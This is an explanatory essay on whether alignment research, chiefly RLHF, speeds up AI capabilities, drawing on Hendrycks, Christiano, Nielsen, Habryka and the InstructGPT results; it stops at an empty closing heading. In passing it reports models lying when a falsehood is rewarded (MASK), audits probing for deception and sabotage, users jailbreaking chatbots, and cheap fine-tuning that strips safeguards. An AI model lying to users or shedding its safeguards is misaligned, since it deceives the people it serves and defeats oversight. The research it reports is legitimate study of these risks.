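# Are the Capability Externalities of Alignment Research Net Harmful?

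## What are capability externalities, and how could they do harm?

A capability externality occurs when safety work unintentionally makes AI more capable or brings powerful AI sooner. Economists call a side effect an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, as factory smoke falls on the neighbours. If powerful AI could one day cause a catastrophe, a laboratory that speeds up its arrival affects everyone, because it leaves them less time to prepare.

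Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, and on checking that they do. It overlaps with ordinary product development because a system that does what people intend is usually more useful. Some people who fear catastrophic AI think that parts of this research do more harm than good. Others with similar fears think that avoiding every side effect on capabilities would mean giving up the most realistic safety work.

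Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use "capability externalities" for cases where a researcher sets out to improve some measure of safety and also raises the model's general capabilities. General capabilities are broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, planning and coding. They do not regard these abilities as bad in themselves. The effect on safety is mixed, because a more intelligent system can avoid accidents more easily but can also do more damage.

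### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Most of the dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. For language models, this training has several stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages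 of training, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his presidency.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

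The contractors then compared outputs. For each of some 33,000 prompts they ranked several answers from the model, which is often easier than writing an ideal answer. The rankings served to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. If it gives one answer the score r₁ and another the score r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

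σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a game. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose a rater prefers the short answer about the president to the rambling one. If the reward model scores the short answer 2.0 and the rambling one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would adjust the scores much more strongly towards the rater's choice.

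Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 in the work on GPT-3, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, a language model that chases its scores without limit drifts into answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single answer, the quantity to maximize is

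r − β ln(p / p₀),

where p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p₀ the probability that the starting model gave it, and β a number that the developers choose. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 from its score.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind established the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. About 900 such choices, which took one person less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which presented the method as a step towards safe AI. Usefulness was also a motive from the start. Christiano and colleagues wrote that overcoming the difficulty of specifying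 goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

### Four routes from safety work to harm

Safety research that achieves its aims could still do harm in at least four ways.

An alignment technique may raise general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training on human preferences does this because users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to satisfy them across summaries, answers and computer code is learning to be generally more intelligent. Lambert thinks preference training mainly changes the style of answers, with a smaller gain in capabilities. The full set of training methods used after pretraining can raise capabilities much more. When the Allen Institute for AI revised only those methods for a small model called OLMoE, the model's average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. That gain reflects several methods besides RLHF, and Lambert interprets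 such gains largely as drawing out abilities that the base model already had. Alignment training can also lower performance. Ouyang and colleagues found losses on some standard tests and called them an "alignment tax".

An alignment technique may make products more useful without changing the model's reasoning. For example, a bank will hesitate to give customers a chatbot that invents account rules. Fixing that fault brings the developer revenue, which attracts investment, and the money pays for chips and researchers for the next, more powerful model. Critics make this argument mainly about ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

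Developers may also take more risk because they feel safer. A company with a better method of catching dangerous behaviour might release a model months earlier or drop some other precaution, just as a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Safety researchers call this risk compensation, and it can happen even when the safety improvement is real and capabilities haven't increased. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a related objection, that safety work creates a false perception of safety and so brings deployment forward. They reply that many companies had no credible safety effort, which made false confidence a problem for later, though one to guard against. That was a fair description of 2022, but the reply is weaker once the leading developers have safety teams whose findings they can cite when they release a model.

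Safety research can also advance capabilities through its ideas and people. Safety researchers publish methods that anyone may use, and they learn skills that capability teams want. For example, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards clearly descends from RLHF. It replaces the human rater with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and is meant to improve performance. Lambert places it among the main areas of innovation in training after pretraining and writes that such newer methods build extensively on the infrastructure and ideas of RLHF. It is harder to say how much of the credit or blame belongs to safety researchers, because reinforcement learning is far older than their work.

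### What counts as a capability

Much of the disagreement about externalities arises because benchmarks can detect a rise in reasoning ability but not a sales contract, a hurried safety review or a researcher's change of employer.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, counts only general capabilities, because researchers can measure them. Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine two attempts to improve a model A. Model B scores better on a safety measure and the same on general tasks, while model C scores better on both. B is the clearer gain, because C's extra intelligence might help or hurt. They recommend that anyone proposing a safety method report both scores. In image recognition, for example, a researcher working on detecting unusual inputs would also report the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

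Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned this advice into a procedure for language models. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. A model's position on that dimension was its capabilities score. They then checked how closely models' rankings on safety benchmarks followed this score. For two common tests of alignment with human preferences, the correlations were 78.7% (MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations) and 62.1% (Chatbot Arena, in which the public chooses between two anonymous answers). The average correlation between one capabilities test and another was 67.5%, so by this measure the preference tests were hardly distinguishable from tests of capability.

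However, this result does not show that every technique that raises a model's MT-Bench score makes the model stronger. Stronger models do better on MT-Bench, but some techniques may raise the score only by making answers clearer. To find out whether a technique improves general capabilities, researchers have to test a model before and after applying it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advised.

Hendrycks's best example of the distinction between safety and general capabilities is truthfulness, which he divides into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia lacks accuracy if its stored information points to Sydney. It lacks calibration if it expresses near certainty about such answers but is right only 60% of the time. It lacks honesty if it has the correct answer, Canberra, but says Sydney because the user seems to want that answer. Improving accuracy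 advances general capabilities. Hendrycks classes calibration and honesty as safety goals and thinks safety researchers should concentrate on those.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), including Hendrycks, tested whether accuracy and honesty are separate in practice. They asked models factual questions in a neutral way and took consistent answers as the models' beliefs. They then raised the same matter in a setting that rewarded a falsehood, such as writing a misleading press statement, and counted a lie whenever the answer contradicted the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%), so the distinction is more than verbal. The experiment does not show that training a model to be honest leaves its general capabilities unchanged.

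Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, argues that people use "capabilities" so loosely, for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, that the case for avoiding externalities becomes especially weak. Unreliability and confidently stated falsehoods keep AI out of many applications. Any work on robustness or honesty that succeeds in practice will therefore make products more valuable, and a rule against such work would exclude much of the safety research worth doing.

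Hendrycks replies that general capabilities and commercial value are different things. Hendrycks grants that companies are more likely to deploy a system that looks safe, but argues that this hastens danger far less than direct work on capabilities does. And anyone who objected to any hastening at all would also have to object to public discussion of AI risk, since that draws attention and money to the field too.

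The two men are closer on this point than their exchange suggests, because neither thinks that commercial value alone should disqualify a line of safety research. The narrow definition gives researchers something they can test, but it leaves out revenue, bolder deployment and the spread of ideas, which may well be the larger effects. Someone who alleges harm by those routes needs evidence about customers, investors and company decisions, and unchanged scores on a reasoning benchmark would not refute the claim.

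### What "net harmful" requires

To call a piece of alignment research net harmful is to claim that the risk of catastrophe is higher with it than it would have been without it. That claim needs a cost, a benefit and a comparison, which one can set out roughly as follows:

change in risk = (months lost × risk added per month) + risk added by bolder behaviour − risk removed by the safety gain.

"Months lost" means the time by which the research brings dangerous AI forward. As an invented example, if a technique brings it forward by three months and each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the technique's safety benefits must lower that chance by more than 0.3 points for it to be worthwhile, before counting any effect on how boldly companies behave. People who agree on the three months can still disagree about whether the technique is worthwhile.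 Someone who thinks that alignment depends on a long chain of discoveries, each needing the one before, will place a high value on each month, because extra staff cannot make up for lost time. Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid these estimates by using a rule of thumb that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capabilities and preferably not affect capabilities.

Every term in the sum is a difference from what would otherwise have happened. If another laboratory would have published the same technique a year later, the research brought the technique forward by a year. It probably brought powerful AI forward by less, since chips, data and money also limit the pace. The benefit is also smaller, though not necessarily by the same amount, because the world would have had the safety gain a year later too. For example, a company might well have developed human feedback to sell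 a better chatbot and never studied whether the technique could keep a more powerful system under control. In that case, the capability gain would have happened anyway, and only the safety research depended on the people who did it.

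## Why do critics say that practical alignment work speeds up AI?

The critics' main target is prosaic alignment, which is alignment work on systems that use today's machine-learning methods, without waiting for new theory. RLHF is the best-known example. Their argument has four steps:

1. Companies find it hard to sell AI that is unreliable or offensive.
2. Prosaic alignment makes AI more reliable and less offensive, which removes that obstacle.
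3. Sales attract investment and rival companies, and both bring powerful AI sooner.
4. Companies would eventually pay for this work anyway, so safety-minded researchers who do it add speed and little safety.

The first three steps can be tested empirically by asking customers why they turned a product down, comparing sales of models with and without a certain kind of training, and looking at what investors and rivals did after a success. The claim that companies would have paid anyway is harder to test because it is about what would have happened without safety researchers. It also includes a judgment about how much early safety work is worth.

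That last step supports the critics' argument only if companies would have done the same work later. If they would have done it at the same time, safety researchers added no speed. Suppose a safety team develops a technique two years before any company would have. For those two years, products are better and money comes in faster, but the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, so making them behave well prevents little harm. By the time models are dangerous, the world would have had the technique anyway.

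Christiano accepts that there was a delay but values it differently. He has always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and thinks it was worth doing early so that researchers could start on the harder problems that follow. On this view, the two years gave researchers practice that a company selling chatbots has less reason to fund. So the disagreement is about whether safety researchers used the time to learn something that would matter for much stronger systems.

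TW123, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a test that takes account of this. TW123 suggests asking whether a project has a chance of reducing catastrophic risk, after counting any effect on timelines (how long until AI is powerful enough to transform or endanger society), and whether markets, governments and social prestige already reward it enough. These questions replace the question of whether the project is "really" alignment. A company may already fund some honesty research, for example, but far too little.

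### Nielsen's and Habryka's versions

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist", meaning that it speeds AI up. He compares ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Nielsen thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be treating AI as a small story. He argues that alignment made AI more attractive to customers, easier to build other products on, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments.

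Nielsen also compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so without those systems there would be no nuclear threat. The comparison shows how a safety feature can make a dangerous technology worth having. However, a chatbot that sometimes offends people is still useful to its owner, unlike a bomb that explodes at random. OpenAI was already selling software developers access to GPT-3 before it applied RLHF to the model. Alignment made AI easier to sell, but the two sides dispute how much difference it made.

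His second complaint is that the safety does not last. People quickly got round the restrictions on the image generator Stable Diffusion and used it to make pornographic fakes. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make a freely available model much more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. If this is typical, ordinary customers get a safer product, malicious users remove the safeguards, and the industry keeps the extra investment.

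By 2025 Nielsen had also come to think that alignment researchers were working on the wrong danger. Most of them worry about an AI system escaping human control, but he worries more about the power that a very capable system gives to whoever holds it, including armies and doomsday cults that have no interest in the developer's idea of good behaviour. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to make their products work. Markets don't supply enough of other kinds of safety, such as ways to stop the spread of cheap and extremely destructive technologies. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

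That conclusion depends heavily on which danger is greater. Nielsen grants that alignment work reduces some risks, including short-term loss of control. Someone who thinks loss of control is the most likely route to catastrophe can accept all his points about customers and investors and still judge the work worthwhile. Nielsen himself did not call for an end to it in 2023. He described a dilemma and said he was torn. Researchers learn fastest from real systems, where they can test ideas and see them fail, and it may be impossible to build safe AI without that experience. But the same work may hasten a disaster while hardly improving the odds of avoiding it.

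Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, had earlier made a narrower claim about RLHF. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that he had spent the previous two years telling people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to the commercial use of language models. According to him, those who disagreed usually replied that the obstacle was not very important, rather than that others would have done the work anyway. He said many of them believed the work might not happen at all without their efforts. Habryka recalled that Christiano had also argued that the obstacle was not very important, because if RLHF were the key to making money, researchers who cared only about capabilities would already have been working on it.

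A prediction made before the event is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards, so ChatGPT's success gives Habryka's prediction some weight. But his account relies on his own memory of private and online conversations, and he said he might be misremembering the details of what Christiano had argued. ChatGPT was trained with RLHF, but its success doesn't show how much RLHF contributed. The efficiency argument has held up less well than its supporters would have liked, because companies do overlook profitable techniques, especially ones that need expensive human labour and haven't yet been shown to work on large models. A safety team that gives the first demonstration can therefore have a large effect on the industry, even if its method looks obvious afterwards.

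### The case that profitable safety is good news

The same facts support a more hopeful argument. If alignment makes products better, companies will adopt it without being persuaded or forced to. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, made this case in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). The alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make a system aligned, and it is negative when alignment improves performance. AE Studio's main example is RLHF. The leading developers all adopted it, probably because they could not compete without it rather than out of fear of catastrophe. The essay also cites a 2022 paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In that paper, alignment training improved the performance of large models but lowered that of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best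 result would be a technique that eliminated the risk of catastrophe and improved performance so much that every developer had to use it.

AE Studio does not claim that such a technique exists. It says RLHF probably won't work on much more powerful systems, and it warns that developers may pass off ordinary capability gains as safety. A reader replied to the essay that even if the alignment tax is negative for today's average product, because alignment work improves it, the tax may be positive for some future, very powerful system, whose safe version could remain harder to build than a dangerous one. Companies' eagerness to adopt some alignment techniques would then be little evidence of whether they will adopt the ones that prevent a catastrophe.

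In 2025 AE Studio compared alignment to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. According to *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, early investment could likewise turn alignment from an expensive precaution into the cheapest option. The comparison is stronger on adoption than on harm. Georgetown, Texas, did switch to renewable power to save money. But a city that buys solar power burns less coal, whereas a developer that adopts RLHF does not train a less capable model as a result and, if anything, can afford to train a more capable one.

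The essay's ten examples of alignment methods that improve performance also vary a good deal in how much they help safety. One is a small model that corrects another model's answers, making them more helpful, more honest and less harmful. Another has a model generate, combine and refine several candidate plans, which raises its success rate on planning tasks. AE Studio describes no measured safety benefit from this second method, so critics could fairly call it capabilities research labeled as alignment.

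AE Studio had turned to this subject after surveying about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers in early 2024. It published the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. About 70% of respondents somewhat or strongly disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents also greatly overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work.

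These figures show that few respondents supported a strict taboo, not that 70% considered the side effects harmless. "Some probability" could mean one in a thousand, and a person who thinks RLHF did great damage could still reject a rule that would forbid nearly all research. AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through posts on two online forums and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response, so the sample consists of volunteers from one community. It also leaves out anyone who had given up alignment research because of its side effects. AE Studio called the project exploratory.

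More than 60% of the same respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio suggests that they think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment work can hardly speed it up. A simpler explanation fits just as well. They may want governments or companies to slow AI down directly, and see no sense in slowing it by not doing alignment research.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (April 2026), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that the competitive pressure to release new models, which people usually fear will make companies skimp on testing, has also given them strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One AI model holds long, realistic conversations with another to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with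 misuse, and a third model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has described this as the first alignment metric that researchers could steadily improve against. Over 2025, the misalignment scores of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell substantially, even as the models became more capable.

Elon Musk's company xAI was the exception, which is a problem for the argument because xAI was in the same race. Competition may reward alignment without forcing every developer to provide it. Improving models against a single metric is also risky, because a developer can lower the score by fixing only the behaviour that the auditor happens to catch. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not continue when models become ten times as capable.

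Even if Rinehart is right, his argument is only partly reassuring for safety researchers. It supports the critics' claim that companies would pay for alignment anyway, and the better companies are at supplying it, the less difference a researcher makes by working on it too. Rinehart and Nielsen largely agree about what the market provides, but Rinehart thinks companies can keep alignment ahead of capabilities if they learn fast enough, while Nielsen thinks the market leaves out what matters most.

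### Is it wise to slow AI by leaving it unhelpful?

Christiano answered the critics at length in early 2023. One of his replies does not depend on how much RLHF contributed to any product. He thinks it is unwise to try to delay AI by declining to make it better at doing what people want. In his view, RLHF does not appear to increase the abilities that make AI dangerous, and it speeds up progress only indirectly, by making systems more useful.

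He compares the critics to someone who lobbies against improving the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. This might keep taxes low, but it is probably counterproductive if the aim is to reduce the harm that taxes do to society, because the needless pain is part of that harm.

The analogy holds in an important way, because in both cases somebody preserves a fault that hurts people now in the hope that their annoyance will prevent something worse. With AI, the fault is that a system does not do what its users intend, which is close to the problem that alignment researchers want to solve. If a developer built powerful systems anyway, it would have less experience of correcting such faults. The tax comparison understates this harm, because a legislature that puts off simplifying taxes still knows how to do it, whereas alignment researchers who avoid working on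 real systems never learn how to fix them.

The analogy with taxes fails because the harms differ in size. A badly designed tax takes people's time and money every year, and the new taxes it prevents would be a similar burden that a later government could repeal. An offensive chatbot is a nuisance, but the event that critics want to delay could be irreversible and kill everyone. If unhelpful chatbots really gave people several more years to prepare, many would accept the annoyance. The mechanism also differs, because painful taxes work through voters, who may not connect a tedious form with the next tax proposal, while a product that customers reject directly earns its developer less money.

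Christiano presented the analogy as an intuitive reaction, and it is best taken as a reason to prefer direct ways of slowing AI, such as limits on training, where they are available. It does not show whether the indirect way would have delayed AI by years or by days. That depends on the size of RLHF's effect, which Christiano and Habryka have both estimated.

### A whole company as the target

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, applied a similar criticism to Anthropic as a company by organizing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its promises, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’*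 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center made three more specific charges: that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement appeared on November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories had very different motives. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears that advanced AI will cause human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Geoffrey Irving, who led early work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback,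 also signed. The range of signatories shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's use of its reputation, but they may not share any view about what speeds up AI.

Nielsen says that alignment makes AI more attractive to investors, and the signatories similarly say that a reputation for safety makes one company more attractive to them. Neither has shown how much investment these effects account for. Investors in Anthropic were also buying a share of a business with some of the best models in the world, and nobody has separated the effect of its models from that of its reputation for safety.

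Anthropic says it builds such models because powerful AI may be coming whatever it does. If so, the company believes, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that place to others who care less about safety. It calls its position "a calculated bet" in a passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quoted mockingly.

The weak point of the bet is its assumption that powerful AI is coming "regardless". A company that builds leading models gives its rivals a reason to hurry, so when powerful AI arrives may depend partly on the bet itself. Earlier in 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the danger as a vicious cycle, in which weaker safety commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken them again. However, a company that holds back alone may fall behind and lose its influence.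 In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the safety problem is. He rates the company highly if competent work by people who care about safety can solve the problem. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone, and he writes that Anthropic's very good models are "not entirely a good thing".

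However, Anthropic's frontier models are not a capability externality, because Anthropic builds them on purpose and hopes to make AI safer by doing so. Hendrycks can therefore lead a campaign against Anthropic and still defend safety research that happens to have commercial value, without contradicting himself. He doesn't object to commercial value alone, but he would prefer safety research not to raise general capabilities even as a side effect, and Anthropic raises them deliberately.

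The difference also affects what we have to compare. We can judge a university researcher who publishes a test for dishonesty by what that test changed, but judging Anthropic requires estimating how fast and how carefully OpenAI, Google and other developers would have moved without it. An alignment researcher at Anthropic falls between these cases. The researcher may regard extra sales of Claude as a regrettable side effect, but the company is counting on them and will spend part of the money on training Claude's successor.

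## How much of ChatGPT's success was due to training on human feedback?

Habryka's case against RLHF depends on how much the technique contributed to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI released the chatbot on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview" and expected little from it. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had used it within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

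That month Habryka wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited it with most of the chatbot's success. Christiano disagreed. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly with ordinary users and had made it easy to try. He added that the public had not noticed how good language models had become since 2020, or even how good GPT-3 already was. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka agreed that this was probably the crux.

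### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3, released in 2020, was a base model. OpenAI sold access to it through an API, which let programmers build it into their own software. It could do useful work, but only for people who knew how to frame a task as text to continue. Long Ouyang, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, explained in Arize's interview *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)* that to get a summary, users pasted in a few articles, each followed by its summary, then added the new article and let the model continue the pattern.

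In January 2021, OpenAI released a model on its API that could follow plain instructions. It was trained only on demonstrations written by people, without reinforcement learning. A year later, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on the API. OpenAI wrote that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

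The name InstructGPT has caused much confusion. In the research paper it means GPT-3 trained with RLHF. The models that customers could use, text-davinci-001 and later text-davinci-002, were trained with what a footnote to the announcement called a "similar but slightly different" process. OpenAI later named this process FeedME and described it as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that raters had scored seven out of seven. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes months of telling dozens of people about odd behaviour in text-davinci-002 "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting that the model was not trained that way.

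The base model also changed. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and was better than GPT-3 at language and code. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on it but did not disclose this until late that year, when it published an index of its models.

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project in which a model answered questions using a web browser. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview that the next version clearly had to be conversational because people who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions. According to OpenAI (2022), training began with people writing conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue, for supervised fine-tuning. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and several rounds of reinforcement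 learning followed.

| Model | Base model | Further training | How people could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-3 | None | API |
| First instruction model (January 2021) | GPT-3 | Supervised, on demonstrations | API |
| InstructGPT in the research paper (2022) | GPT-3 | Supervised, then RLHF | Research |
| text-davinci-001 (2022) | GPT-3 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated answers | API |
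| text-davinci-002 (2022) | GPT-3.5 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated answers | API |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | GPT-3.5 | RLHF | API |
| ChatGPT (November 30, 2022) | GPT-3.5 | Supervised on dialogues, then RLHF | Free chat website |

Taken literally, Habryka's claim is wrong. ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in its base model, training data, format and means of access, as well as its training method. Habryka knew of some updates to GPT-3 but guessed that none was major. His claim could still be roughly right if the other changes made little difference to the public.

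### What the InstructGPT experiment measured

Ouyang and colleagues produced the best measurements of what each stage of training contributes. They trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. At each size they compared the plain model, the plain model with a well-chosen prompt, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Two of the researchers chose the prompt by each spending an hour competing to find the best one. Contractors judged the models' answers to requests from customers whose earlier requests had not been used in training. Nearly half of the requests were for writing of some kind, and about 8% were for chat.

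The raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given the prompt. This result shows how much a model's usefulness can depend on what happens after pretraining. But InstructGPT was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the result can't settle the argument between Habryka and Christiano. The comparisons among the largest models are more informative on that question.

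| Preferred model (175 billion parameters) | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71% |
| InstructGPT | Supervised model | 73% |
| Supervised model | GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 70% |
| Supervised model | GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 73% |

The third row shows the effect of reinforcement learning alone, which is large. Two raters comparing the same pair of answers agreed only about 73% of the time, so a model can hardly win much more often than that unless its answers are obviously better.

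One can roughly estimate each stage's share by converting win rates into score differences, where a win rate w corresponds to a difference of ln(w / (1 − w)). The final model won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3, a difference of 1.73, and 73.4% of comparisons with the supervised model, a difference of 1.01. By this estimate, reinforcement learning accounted for nearly 60% of the total improvement and supervised fine-tuning for the rest. The estimate is fragile, because the same arithmetic would place the supervised model slightly behind GPT-3 with a good prompt, but it came out ahead in the experiment.

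The last two rows of the table support Christiano's argument. FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks, such as classification and short question answering, rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. The supervised model was trained on only about 13,000 prompts, but they resembled what customers actually asked for. Raters preferred it to the FLAN and T0 models by about the same margin as they preferred InstructGPT to it. Choosing better examples therefore improved the ratings about as much as adding reinforcement learning did.

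Reinforcement learning also took little computing. The supervised stage used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second), the full RLHF version used 60, and the pretraining of GPT-3 used 3,640. OpenAI thought that so little extra training could teach the model few new abilities, and said the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out with a prompt.

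The experiment has an important gap for the dispute about ChatGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues did not test a model like Christiano's hypothetical rival to it. Their supervised model learned from a fixed set of demonstrations, while Christiano's would have learned from good dialogues, and its makers could have kept collecting better ones. The experiment also relied on about 40 contractors who compared answers side by side, so we can't infer from their verdict how many members of the public would have noticed the difference with only one chatbot to try.

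### Two models on the same base

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 a few days before ChatGPT. It had the same GPT-3.5 base as text-davinci-002 but had been trained with RLHF, so comparing the two looks like a natural experiment on the effect of RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons and thought they showed "real but modest effects".

Part of the improvement may have been longer answers. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, a news report on the release, cited OpenAI as saying that the new model could write longer texts. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it admitted that the chatbot was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Raters comparing two answers may well reward extra length that users don't want.

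The comparison may also understate RLHF's contribution, because many of the top-rated answers used to train text-davinci-002 came from other models. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said these were a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few base models among them. If some had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 was learning to imitate answers that RLHF had already improved, and a company that had never developed RLHF could not have made as good a supervised model. OpenAI did not specify how it had trained the models in the mix. It also warned that it might have trained different models on different data, so the gap between the two models compared could reflect more than the change of method.

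FeedME also relied on human ratings, but used them to choose which answers to imitate rather than to build a reward model. If text-davinci-002 was nearly as good as text-davinci-003, that suggests only that OpenAI could have managed without reinforcement learning, since both models were trained using human feedback.

Habryka mainly replied that RLHF gives more flexibility in what a model can be trained to do, and that writing enough examples to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things would have been much more painful. He said such remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. A commenter added that average scores on tame tests are a poor guide to how a model will behave when thousands of strangers try to make it misbehave. This is a good objection to relying on head-to-head comparisons, because a company can live with answers that are a little worse on average but may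 withdraw a product over one grotesque reply in ten thousand.

The InstructGPT experiment gives this objection only mixed support. On a test designed to draw out offensive text, the supervised model was the least toxic that Ouyang and colleagues tried, but raters also liked it least, perhaps because its answers were very short or broken. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, no better without such a request, and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text. RLHF had trained the model to follow instructions, including instructions to be offensive. Training a model to refuse took further work, some of which OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

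### Sydney and the other chatbots

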